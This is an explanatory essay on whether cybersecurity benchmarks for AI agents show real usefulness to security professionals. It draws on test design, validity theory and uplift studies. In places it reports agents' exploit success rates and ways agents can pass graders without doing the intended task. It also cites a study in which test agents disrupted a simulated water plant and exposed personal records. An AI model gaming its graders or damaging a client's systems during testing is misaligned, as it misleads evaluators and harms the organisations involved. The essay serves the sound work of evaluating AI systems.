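# Cybersecurity benchmarks as evidence that AI helps security professionals

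## Security work, AI agents and the tests they are given

A cybersecurity benchmark is a fixed set of security tasks with a scoring rule, such as forty practice machines to break into and one point for each success. Researchers and AI developers use benchmarks to compare AI systems. Companies, governments and journalists often read the same scores as evidence that AI helps security professionals. They may be right, but the score alone does not establish this, because it measures how an AI system performed on prepared tasks rather than what people get done at work.

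### What security professionals do

Penetration testers attack a client's systems with permission and report the weaknesses they find. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares the exercise to a health check, which catches high blood pressure while there is still time to treat it. Vulnerability researchers look for flaws that nobody has reported yet, usually in software that many organisations run. They read code, or feed a program malformed input until it crashes. A flaw that becomes public normally gets an entry, called a CVE, in a shared catalogue named Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Reverse engineers work out what a finished program does without its source code, which is how analysts learn what a piece of malware is for.

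Other professionals work on defence. Some do alert triage, which means sorting the alerts that monitoring tools raise, many of them harmless. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists the role's tasks as validating alerts, finding their causes, telling benign activity from malicious, and escalating anything that could do immediate damage. Incident responders take over when an attack is real. CISA's list for that job includes judging the attack's scope and urgency, collecting what the intruder left behind, recommending repairs and following the case through to its resolution. Responders also write a great deal, including a running record of the incident, a findings report and a review afterwards. The IT staff who run the systems often handle patching, the installation of corrected software, which is slower than it sounds.

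### One penetration test, from scope to report

Suppose a water company hires a testing firm to attack its office network. The 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US standards agency NIST, divides such a job into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Analysis takes place alongside these phases, and repairs follow.

During planning, before any testing begins, the company and the firm agree which systems are in scope and which are off limits (NIST's example is a payroll database too important to risk). They also agree the permitted techniques, the working hours, whom to phone if something breaks, and what to do if the testers find a real intruder. These terms make up the rules of engagement. Under the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024), the company must also hand over its network diagrams and any current vulnerability assessment,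 agree a realistic amount of time for the test, and name staff whom the lead tester can reach throughout.

During discovery, the testers identify the machines on the network, the services they run and the versions of their software. They then compare their findings with databases of known flaws. Scanners do this comparison automatically, though NIST warns that they have high false-positive rates. A person working by hand is much slower but can spot new or obscure flaws that a scanner would miss.

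In the attack stage of a penetration test, the testers exploit a flaw to prove that it exists, whereas a scanner checks only whether it might. The first success often gives them only limited access, so they return to the discovery stage and use what they have learned to find the next weakness. Most penetration tests look for combinations of flaws that together give more access than any single flaw would. The testers work on systems that other people are using, and a careless step can take one down. They log their actions, partly so that the company can distinguish them from a real attacker's.

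Analysis means weeding out false positives, sorting the real flaws by severity and looking for their causes. Twenty out-of-date servers may be twenty findings with one cause, a broken patching process. If the testers gain administrator rights on a critical system, they tell the client at once rather than waiting for the report.

The report lists the weaknesses, rates the risk and recommends fixes, sometimes in separate versions for managers and engineers. The water company's staff then try each patch on a comparable test system, get approval for the change, install it and verify the result, ideally by having someone repeat the original test. Meanwhile, the testers remove whatever they left on the network. NIST observes that a security test is much more valuable if it leads to a repair plan that somebody carries out. Benchmarks most often imitate the break-in, which to the client is a means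 of getting those repairs made.

### The main test formats

*PACEbench* (2025) places the existing benchmarks on a spectrum that runs from quiz questions to simulations of a whole attack. Five formats matter most.

Exam questions are the easiest tests to run, because a computer can mark thousands of answers in minutes. CyberMetric has more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from cryptography to disaster recovery, and *CyberCertBench* (2026) uses questions like those in professional certification exams. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), a study of AI in incident response for police forces, argues that such questions measure knowledge of security but show little about whether a system could handle an attack.

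Capture-the-flag challenges, or CTFs, come from a competitive hobby. Organisers hide a secret string, the flag, inside deliberately vulnerable software, and competitors solve the challenge by recovering it. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes the best-known collection, Cybench, which took 40 tasks from four competitions. Cybench measures a task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team needed to solve it, which ranges from two minutes to 25 hours.

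CVE reproduction tasks use real software with a flaw that its maintainers have since repaired. In CyberGym, which has 1,507 such tasks, an AI system has to produce an input that crashes the old version of a program but not the repaired one. The designers can make a task much easier or harder by changing how much they reveal. The task resembles a search for an unknown flaw if the system gets only the code. If it also gets a description of the flaw, or the repair itself, the task is closer to the work of someone who has read the public announcement and is looking for unpatched systems.

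A cyber range is a simulated network. MHBench, another of Yan's examples, has 40 such networks, each with 22 to 50 machines. Ten of the networks recreate real incidents, such as the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax. To succeed, an agent must reach valuable data, which usually requires moving from one machine to another several times.

Live targets are real networks with real users. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had people and AI systems look for security flaws in a university network of about 8,000 machines. A researcher watched the AI systems at all times, ready to stop them, while the university's IT staff watched the network. Such a test is costly, and nobody can repeat it exactly because the staff patch the flaws it reveals. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes the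 general trade-off: fixed questions don't capture how an attack unfolds, tests that run real code cost more, and simulations may still leave out the complications of real systems.

### Model, scaffold and agent

Outside the exam format, benchmarks usually test an agent, which is a language model combined with software called a scaffold. A model takes in text, puts out text and stops. As Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains, it has no memory between calls, and it can request a command but cannot run one. The scaffold runs the commands and holds the instructions, the tools, the memory and the rule for when to stop. Many people call the scaffold a harness, but Hugging Face's glossary uses that word only for the part that repeatedly calls the model and carries out its requests, and notes that usage varies.

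A small CTF shows the loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools.
2. The model puts out a command to list the files on the practice machine. The scaffold runs it and adds the result to the text.
3. Given this longer text, the model puts out a command to open a settings file. The file turns out to contain a scrambled string.
4. The model puts out a command to unscramble the string, and the result looks like a flag.
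5. The model submits it. A grading program compares it with the stored answer and awards one point or none.

Each step depends on the scaffold's design. Yan reports that in Cybench's original set-up, the agent's memory held only the task description and the last three exchanges, and a run without hints ended after 15 steps. The agent lost a useful file name from five steps back unless the model had repeated it. A different scaffold could have kept the name without any change to the model. This is why Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that a test of "an agent" tests the model and the harness working together.

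### Agent alone, person alone, person with agent

Almost every benchmark score measures what an agent achieves alone, and even that varies from run to run. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task. It has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. The 98% figure matters more to someone who can easily check the answers, and the 42% figure to someone who has to rely on the agent every time.

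Cybench's solve times roughly measure what competition teams achieve without an agent. The contest that Lin and colleagues ran tested agents alone and people without those agents on the same network. Neither measures what a person achieves *with* an agent, which a security manager needs to know when deciding whether to buy one.

Uplift is the difference the AI makes to the person:

$$\text{uplift} = \text{average outcome with AI} - \text{average outcome with the usual tools}$$

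The agent's own score does not appear in the formula and is only loosely connected to its result. Suppose a client's network has ten real flaws. A tester with the usual tools finds six of them in a 40-hour week. An agent working alone finds eight, which would be a high benchmark score of 80%.

If the agent's eight flaws include all six of the tester's, and the tester can use the agent's results without spending time on them, the two together find eight, an uplift of two. If the agent's eight include the four that the tester misses, together they find all ten, an uplift of four. But if the agent files 40 reports, eight real and 32 false, and each takes two hours to check, a tester who spends the whole week checking gets through 20 and confirms four flaws on average. The uplift is then minus two, although the agent found eight flaws in all three cases.

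Uplift also depends on which outcome is measured. If the client's staff can repair only five flaws before the next test, finding ten instead of six produces no uplift in repaired flaws, though it may let the staff choose more serious ones to repair. Conversely, an agent that fails every CTF might still save a tester a day by explaining unfamiliar code or drafting the report.

Researchers use "uplift" in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the think tank RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, that the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for help to people with harmful aims, and that OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another. The paper defines uplift as an improvement and prefers "treatment effect" for a change that could be positive or negative. The plain subtraction described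 above can give a negative result, which matters to a buyer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls uplift poorly defined and hard to measure. It recommends measuring at several key points in the work instead of once at the end.

The term "usual tools" also needs a definition. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the comparison group in safety studies of chemical and biological risks often gets basic internet access but no AI. A working security team has scanners, search engines and colleagues, and may well already have last year's AI model. A new system could show a large uplift over a toolkit from 2022 but hardly any over what the team used last month.

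### The dispute over the scores

People who work with these benchmarks disagree about whether they overstate or understate AI's abilities. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) argues that they overstate them. A CTF is an isolated puzzle with a single objective and a guaranteed flaw, whereas a tester on a client's network cannot be sure there is a flaw to find. The paper also says that no earlier benchmark reports false positives, which strongly affect whether a tool is usable. That is a fair criticism of most benchmarks, although Lin and colleagues published the share of valid reports for each person and agent in their live test.

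Lin and colleagues worry about the opposite error, that benchmarks understate what AI can do. When they wrote in 2025, leading models scored around 50% or lower on several well-known security benchmarks, yet AI developers were already reporting that real attackers used AI often and successfully. They took the mismatch as a sign that benchmarks leave out much of what matters on real systems. That inference is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker picks the target, adds human skill and may need to succeed only once, so a model with a middling average score could easily contribute to many real break-ins.

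The main problem with public benchmarks is now high scores rather than low ones. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios in July 2026 that the company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). By the end of 2025, Armadin considered the public tests "useless" and "totally saturated", meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish one system from another. Slater sells AI-run attack testing and so has a reason to think highly of it. But Slater also said that the field is "very far away" from measuring whether an agent can do something dangerous in a real environment, which would be an unusual claim to make in a sales pitch.

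The two camps are partly talking about different things. Those who say that benchmarks overstate usefulness are thinking of a person working with the agent, including the hours that person spends checking its output, while those who say that benchmarks understate ability are thinking of the agent acting alone on a real network. Both could be right about the same agent. It might get into systems that nobody would have expected from its benchmark scores, and still overwhelm a testing team with false reports.

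## What would make a score evidence of usefulness

Long before anyone scored an AI agent, psychologists and teachers wanted to use scores on exams and personality tests to draw conclusions that went well beyond the tests. The theory of when they may do so centres on validity, which means how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score. Messick wrote in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of the meaning people give a score, not of the test itself. Cybench is therefore neither valid nor invalid in itself. There could be excellent evidence that a high Cybench score shows an agent can solve competition puzzles, but no evidence that it shows the agent would help a penetration tester.

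### Content, criterion, construct and external validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the source of much of the vocabulary. A test has content validity if its items are a fair sample of the work its designers care about. To get a fair sample, they define the whole range of that work and draw from it systematically. The designers of a penetration-testing benchmark could list everything penetration testers do in a year, from agreeing the scope to writing the report, and take tasks from each part. Forty break-ins, however difficult, would be a poor sample because they would cover only one part of the list.

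Criterion validity is how well a test's scores predict a real outcome, called the criterion. To measure it, a researcher gives the test, separately measures the outcome for the same subjects, and calculates the correlation. The test doesn't have to resemble the job. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a test with blocks may predict something the employer does care about. A security researcher could record the CTF scores of 20 agents and then count the confirmed flaws that each finds per working day on clients' networks. If the high scorers find more flaws, the CTF has criterion validity for that purpose. The study works only if the agents' scores differ. Messick lists a narrow range of scores among the reasons researchers sometimes have to do without criterion studies, and scores on a saturated benchmark have a narrow range.

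Construct validity matters when nobody has a criterion or a list of tasks that they fully trust. A construct is an attribute that people cannot observe directly, such as anxiety or skill at breaking into unfamiliar software. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with other people's ratings of the students' tenseness, that supports the anxiety explanation. If they have almost no correlation with career aims or social class, ambition becomes unlikely.

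The same method works for an agent that reproduces most of the known flaws in a benchmark. The agent may be skilled at analysing code, or its model may have memorised public write-ups of those flaws during training. Testing it on equally hard flaws that became public after the training ended can distinguish the two explanations, because a skilled agent should do about as well as before, while one that relies on memory should do much worse.

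*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes another check, which uses many benchmarks at once. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) more strongly than with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If agents' CTF scores correlated as strongly with their scores on ordinary programming tests as with their other security scores, a high CTF score might be evidence of little more than programming ability.

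*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963) defines external validity as the question of which other people, settings and measures an effect extends to. Internal validity is whether the treatment made a difference in the experiment itself. Suppose students with an AI agent solve CTFs 30% faster than students without one. The result has internal validity if the agent caused the difference, and not if the stronger students happened to get the agent. It has external validity for a testing firm if experienced testers would gain something similar on a client's network. Campbell and Stanley warn that nobody can fully answer the external question, and that improving one kind of validity often harms the other. For example, giving every student an identical practice machine makes it easier to tell whether the agent caused the difference, but practice machines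 are less like a real network.

### Consequences, and validity as an argument

Messick thought that splitting validity into separate kinds let people pick whichever was convenient. In Messick's unified version, every kind of evidence informs a single judgement about whether an interpretation of a score, and the actions people take because of it, are justified. Any test can leave out important parts of the ability it is meant to measure, or pick up something irrelevant. An irrelevant factor can make a score too low, as when an agent finds the flaw but loses the point over the format of its answer, or too high, as when the task contains an accidental clue.

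Messick also treated the consequences of using a test as part of its validity. Ho's *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a Stanford course project, gives a small security example. Four models each had 30 minutes to test a simulated business website and 30 minutes to test the simulated control system of a water-treatment plant. Ho counted how many of the known flaws each model reported and separately measured the harm it caused. Claude Haiku found eight of the plant's ten flaws, far more than any other model, but the plant passed only 17% of the automatic checks on its operation during that run. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found the most flaws on the website, eight of eleven, but exposed personal records more than 21,000 times, counting repeats. The two weakest models exposed no records but found almost no flaws.

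A water company that chose its agent by the number of flaws found in Ho's eight runs would have picked the agent that disrupted the plant. Eight runs are too few to establish a general trade-off between finding flaws and doing damage, and Ho does not present them as a ranking.

Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns: what a score means and whether a particular use of it is justified. Ho's results show why someone might separate them, since the flaw counts could measure flaw-finding accurately and still be a bad basis for a purchase. For a buyer, the dispute is mostly about words, because the buyer needs evidence on both concerns whether or not the second counts as "validity".

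Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the testing literature gave much better guidance on how to run each type of study than on which types to run. Kane's remedy is to write out the reasoning that leads from the score to the decision, including all its assumptions, and then gather evidence first for the assumptions that look weakest. Kane calls this reasoning the interpretive argument, and the case for believing it the validity argument.

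### The chain from score to usefulness

Suppose a vendor's agent has broken into 32 of 40 practice machines, and the vendor concludes that it would help a client's penetration testers. Written out in Kane's way, the argument needs five claims:

1. The agent broke into the 32 machines in the way the designers intended.
2. The 40 machines represent the job.
3. The agent does about as well under live conditions.
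4. Professionals can use what it produces.
5. Professionals do better with it than with the tools they already have.

To check that the agent solved the tasks as intended, someone has to read the records of its runs and try to fool the grading program. The score doesn't show this if the agent found the answer in a leftover file or if the program gives credit for less than a break-in.

A job analysis, which is a study of what testers do and how much each part matters, could show whether the machines represent the work. Messick recommends choosing tasks by their importance in the work, because a test can contain only relevant tasks and still leave out most of the work.

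To show that a benchmark score predicts how well agents work under live conditions, researchers have to run the same agents in both settings and compare the results. A high score would not carry over if the agents did well only because every practice machine had a flaw to find and nobody was defending it.

Whether professionals can use an agent's output depends on its precision (the share of its reported flaws that are real), how long each report takes to check, whether a tester can reproduce the finding from the report, and any damage the agent does to the client's systems. Unlike a grading program, a tester has no stored answer to compare the reports with.

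The last claim is about uplift, so it needs a comparison of people with and without the agent. Campbell and Stanley held that scientific evidence requires at least one comparison, and that studying a single group once, after the treatment, has almost no scientific value. A customer's report that its team found 30 flaws with the agent has this weakness, because the same team might have found 28 with its old scanner. Randomly assigning people to the two conditions gives the best comparison, but such trials have their own difficulties, which *RCTS & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects from 16 experts who have worked on them.

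The vendor's conclusion relies on all five claims, so the doubts multiply. A buyer who is 80% confident in each claim, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should be only about 33% confident in the whole chain:

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

If any step in the argument from score to usefulness fails, the score gives no good reason to think the agent useful, though the agent may still be good at something the benchmark never tested. A buyer does not always need every step. If a sound trial shows that testers similar to the buyer's do better work with the agent, its score on practice machines hardly matters.

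The earlier links still matter because trials are slow and new models arrive every few weeks. If researchers had shown that scores on some benchmark predict the results of trials, a buyer could use that benchmark to judge the next model in a day. Such a connection needs evidence. Paskov and colleagues write that benchmarks alone poorly predict later effects, especially on economically or strategically important tasks.

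### What reviews of AI benchmarks found

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of the subject. It started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. After a keyword search and a language model narrowed these down, 29 experts chose and examined 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. For each paper, they answered 21 questions covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions its designers drew.

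Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About a third of the papers (32.4%) made a comparison with human performance, and 31.2% made one with a more realistic setting. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability being measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

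Convenience also determined the choice of material for many benchmarks, with 12.3% relying entirely on convenient sources and another 27.0% doing so in part. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so an AI system's score on the exam is a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers. CTF puzzles may have a similar bias because their designers write them for human teams to solve during a competition.

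Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. If the vendor's 40 machines are a random sample of similar machines, a score of 32 is compatible with a true success rate from about 65% to 90%. A rival agent that broke into 28 of them might be just as good.

The review is limited as evidence about security because it covers language-model benchmarks in general, stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released without peer review. The experts also disagreed on some judgements. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Some of the percentages could therefore change with different reviewers, but the shortage of real tasks and statistics is too large for reviewer disagreement to explain. AI research is not unusually careless about validity. Schimmack argues in *The Validation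 Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, studied tests of agents, focusing mainly on the beginning of the chain. They say a benchmark needs task validity, meaning that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity, meaning that the grading program reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. They drew up a checklist from 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier research and their own experience, and applied it to ten of the benchmarks, including Cybench. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how their designers reported results.

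Some of the errors were large. The benchmark τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and includes requests that an agent should refuse. Its grading program counted an unchanged database as success on those tasks, so an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. Other errors made scores too low. In the web-browser section of OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of the 46 tasks had broken because the websites had changed, which lowered one leading agent's score by 28 percentage points.

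The study's security example is CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications with known flaws. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist while the benchmark was being developed. For one type of attack, the grading program checked for a trace that an agent could leave even when the attack failed. For another, the practice network contained an unintended shortcut to the goal. Fixing such problems reduced the overestimate of performance by 33 percentage points, and security experts confirmed the result. An error that large could easily reverse a buyer's decision, and the buyer could not have detected it from the score alone.

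Other researchers have begun to use the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) assesses its own benchmark of AI research agents against it and identifies the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the main gap. So a benchmark can do well on the early links of the chain without providing any evidence on the last.

### A 90% detector in mostly sound code

Even a benchmark with no errors can mislead if flaws are much more common in the test than in real work. Suppose an AI detector examines pieces of code one at a time. It catches 90% of the flawed pieces and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Its precision depends on the share of pieces that are flawed, *p*, which statisticians call the base rate:

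$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}$$

The designers of a test set might make half of the pieces flawed, because that gives them plenty of flaws to test on. In a real product, perhaps one piece in 100 is flawed. If a professional needs 30 minutes to check each report, the same detector gives these results:

| Per 1,000 pieces of code | Test set, half flawed | Real code, 1 in 100 flawed |
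|---|---|---|
| Flawed pieces | 500 | 10 |
| Real flaws reported | 450 | 9 |
| Sound pieces wrongly reported | 50 | 99 |
| Precision | 90% | about 8% |
| Checking time per real flaw | 33 minutes | 6 hours |

The detector's error rates are the same in the right-hand column, but there is far more sound code to raise false alarms about, so the professional has to check 12 reports for each real flaw. The calculation assumes that these rates also hold outside the test, which is optimistic if real code is messier. If every task in a benchmark contains a flaw, as in a CTF, there is no sound code and the score cannot reflect this problem.

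When flaws are rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more flaws. If the detector caught all ten flaws instead of nine, the time spent per real flaw would fall only from 6 hours to about 5.5. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the sound code instead of 10%, that time would fall to about one hour. A benchmark that counts only the flaws caught would reflect only the smaller improvement.

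Six hours per flaw may still be worthwhile. Without the detector, a team that read all 1,000 pieces at 30 minutes each would spend 500 hours to find at most ten flaws, or at least 50 hours per flaw. With it, the team spends 54 hours and finds nine, which is better unless the missed flaw is a critical one. The seriousness of the flaws also matters, since six hours is little time to spend finding a hole that would let an intruder into a payroll database and a lot to spend finding one that nobody could exploit.

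Faster checking would also help. If each report came with an input that crashes the program, a computer could run the inputs and discard any report whose input causes no crash. If each report took one minute of a professional's time, the professional would spend 12 minutes per real flaw instead of six hours.

The answer changes again if the team already has a decent scanner. Suppose the scanner has already found seven of the nine flaws the detector found. The team can skip those seven reports, but the other 101 still take about 50 hours to check and contain only two new flaws, so the team spends about 25 hours on each new flaw.

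## How benchmark tasks are chosen, and which parts of the job they cover

Most benchmark designers have looked for existing tasks with known answers that a program could mark, rather than starting from a list of everything the job involves. They have found these tasks in hacking competitions, databases of old security flaws, bug bounty programmes and exam websites. Each source has its own bias, which carries over to the benchmark.

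### Where the tasks come from

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 puzzles that competition organisers wrote for professional-level contests. The team looked for recent tasks that resembled real hacking and varied widely in difficulty. All the puzzles date from 2022 to 2024, which makes it less likely that a model saw the solutions during training. Old puzzles often stop working, so the team wrote a solution script for each one and checked that it still produced the flag. Besides the usual all-or-nothing scoring, a second mode splits each puzzle into smaller questions, such as which file contains the password, and gives partial credit.

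The puzzles cover the field unevenly. Of the 40 tasks in the full list that Zhang and colleagues published, 16 are about cryptography, eight about web security, six about reverse engineering, four about forensics and only two about exploiting a running program. The other four are miscellaneous. An agent could raise its score a lot by getting better at breaking badly designed ciphers. Contest organisers like such puzzles, but a water company that hires testers for its office network mostly pays for other kinds of work.

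Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) built *NYU CTF Bench* from one annual competition at New York University. They collected 568 puzzles and kept 200 after checking by hand that each still ran and an agent could still solve it. Only 15 of the 200 are forensics puzzles, the category closest to an incident responder's work.

Other designers start from flaws in real software. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) drew its tasks from all the CVEs published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. It kept only flaws that affected free, open-source web applications, were rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity, did not depend on one platform such as Windows, and could be reproduced by the team. That left 40, of which 12 are in content-management software such as WordPress. An agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight goals, such as logging in as the administrator, reading a secret table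 or knocking the site offline. The best agents in the original study exploited about 13% of the flaws. Less than a year later, *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on the same version of the benchmark.

*CyberGym* (2025) is far larger, with 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. According to Yan, its designers searched each project's history for the change that fixed a flaw and had a language model turn the programmer's note about the change into a description. They threw out notes that were vague about the flaw's location or cause. All the flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously feeds malformed input to open-source programs. CyberGym therefore covers memory errors that an automatic tool can find in C and C++ programs, but not problems such as stolen passwords or misconfigured servers.

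*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts where CyberGym stops, giving agents an input that triggers a flaw and requiring them to develop it into an exploit, an attack that runs code the system should not allow. The 898 tasks cover ordinary programs (520), the JavaScript engine in Chrome (185) and the core of the Linux operating system (193). With two hours per task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. For those runs, the team had switched off standard protections, such as the random placement of code in memory. When they switched them on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. The lower figures are the better guide for professionals, whose targets normally have the protections on.

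BountyBench (2025) uses 40 flaws for which organisations had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485 each. Agents must find, exploit or repair a flaw, depending on the task. A payment is evidence that the software's owner cared about the flaw. Competition puzzles lack such evidence. But the set excludes flaws that nobody pays for and flaws in the private office networks that many penetration testers work on.

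*CyberCertBench* contains 437 exam questions from four certification areas, taken from websites where candidates share them. Duplicates were removed and the answers were checked by hand. An agent must select all the right options and no wrong ones. The paper acknowledges that people tend to share questions they found difficult or surprising. Questions with images or drag-and-drop answers had to be left out, and practical configuration tasks are scarce.

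Benchmarks of defenders' work are newer. For ExCyTIn-Bench (2025), Microsoft researchers and their colleagues simulated eight attacks on a test organisation, stored the resulting logs in 57 tables and generated 589 questions that an agent can answer by searching the tables. This resembles an incident responder's work more than any CTF does. But the questions come from the attacks, so the agent never has to decide that an alert is harmless, a task that takes up much of an analyst's day.

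### How designers measure difficulty

Zhang and colleagues had to reconstruct many of Cybench's first solve times. For each puzzle in the largest group, they measured the time from the start of the competition to the earliest solution among the eight teams that had solved everything. If all eight teams worked on something else first, the solve time includes that work.

Estimating the solve time for another puzzle took more guesswork. The organisers announced 4 hours and 52 minutes into the contest that four teams had solved it. They had released a second batch of puzzles at the four-hour mark and labelled this one easy, so Zhang and colleagues assumed it was in that batch and estimated 52 minutes. If it was in the first batch, the true time could be more than five times as long.

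Even an exact first solve time measures only the fastest of many teams, whose members may specialise in such puzzles. A typical tester working alone could need much longer.

In 2024, first solve time predicted which puzzles AI could solve. Without hints, no model in the original study solved a puzzle that had taken people more than 11 minutes, though government testers who allowed more steps got one model to solve a 75-minute puzzle. Newer agents solve most of the puzzles, whereas the best systems in 2024 solved less than 20%. *CT0* (2026) reports that a security vendor's model, alias3, solved 28 of 33 Cybench puzzles and GPT-5.5 solved 27, with three attempts at each puzzle and up to 300 steps per attempt.

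Expert hours would be a better guide to the labour an agent might save, but the published hours are easy to misread. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues report 5 to 24 person-hours per flaw in CVE-Bench, which is the time the benchmark's builders spent installing the vulnerable application and reproducing the attack, often with a published example to follow. A tester who finds the application already running skips the installation but may have to find the flaw without an example, so the figure could be too high or too low as an estimate of the tester's time.

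Severity scores are higher for flaws that are easier to exploit as well as for those that do more damage, so a benchmark designer who picks only critical flaws probably ends up with easier ones.

Bounties reflect what a flaw is worth to the buyer, which can differ from how hard it is to exploit. Yan describes ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Google offers the same $10,000 for the first working exploit of each, but Mythos Preview achieved full control with only 18 of them. In SCONE-Bench, agents attack copies of blockchain contracts and are scored on the money they could have stolen, so a simple flaw in a contract that holds a lot of money counts for more than a subtle one in a nearly empty contract. Money is still a reasonable measure of importance, and Messick advised choosing tasks by their importance in the work.

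Some difficulty scales rest on judgement. In NYU CTF Bench, the puzzle writers gave each puzzle between 1 and 500 points according to how hard they thought it was. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* has five levels, from high-school beginners to elite researchers. CyberCertBench sets its "human expert" level at 80%, a typical exam pass mark, although this is the minimum a newly certified person must score. None of these measures shows how long ordinary professionals take over the same task, which a manager needs to know to estimate how many hours an agent would save.

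### Comparing the tasks with the job

The best published count of coverage uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network, gaining more privileges or stealing data. In *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*, Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues calculated what share of the tasks in six benchmarks belongs to each tactic. The benchmarks were NYU CTF Bench, MHBench, AI-Pentest-Benchmark, 3CB, a practice Windows network called GoAD, and the test network for an agent called AutoAttacker.

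| Benchmark | Getting in | After getting in | Moving between machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Pentest-Benchmark | 69% | 15% | 0% |
| NYU CTF Bench | 7% | 25% | 0% |
| 3CB | 13% | 33% | 7% |
| GoAD | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AutoAttacker | 28% | 28% | 6% |
| MHBench | 17% | 42% | 11% |

"Getting in" covers reconnaissance, preparation and first access. "After getting in" covers keeping access, gaining privileges, moving between machines and collecting data, so it includes the last column. The remaining tasks belong to tactics, such as avoiding detection, that attackers may use at various points.

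Missotten and colleagues conclude that benchmarks neglect what happens after the break-in. They cite a claim that attackers spend about 80% of their time moving between machines, which comes from a security company's 2016 white paper that is no longer online. They also cite the 11-day median time that intruders stayed undetected in 2024, but this includes any time the intruders spent waiting. They acknowledge that penetration tests have contractual time limits and rarely include such long operations. The share of a tester's work that happens after the break-in is therefore unknown, but it is certainly above zero, because the next step after a first break-in is often to move to another machine.

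The same study criticises benchmarks for leaving out Windows, which runs on most office computers. MHBench has no Windows machines, CVE-Bench excludes Windows-only flaws, and ExploitGym does not cover Windows, iOS or Android. Open-source software on Linux is easier to copy, package and share, so designers' convenience has probably influenced which systems agents practise on.

ATT&CK describes what attackers do, so it can't show every part of a security professional's job that the benchmarks leave out. An agent could master all 14 tactics without ever agreeing on a scope or writing a report. NIST's NICE Workforce Framework describes the people who do security work, dividing the field into work roles and listing the tasks, knowledge and skills for each. The roles cover governance, system design, daily operation and investigation as well as protection against attacks. Most of the benchmarks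 above cover only a small part of the framework, mainly vulnerability analysis, with some forensics and investigation.

A list of tasks gives no indication of how much time each one takes. For that, researchers would need a job-task analysis based on practitioners' records or estimates of their hours. Even without those figures, a comparison with the water company's penetration test shows large gaps:

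| Part of the job | Do these benchmarks score it? |
|---|---|
| Agreeing the scope and rules | No, the designers set both in advance |
| Finding weaknesses | Yes: CVE-Bench and CyberGym without hints, BountyBench |
| Proving that a flaw is exploitable | Yes: CVE-Bench, ExploitGym, BountyBench |
| Moving through the network | MHBench, but neither CVE-Bench nor ExploitGym |
| Leaving the client's systems undamaged | Hardly, and CVE-Bench rewards some damage |
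| Judging the risk to the business | Only the technical part, in ExploitGym |
| Writing the report | No |
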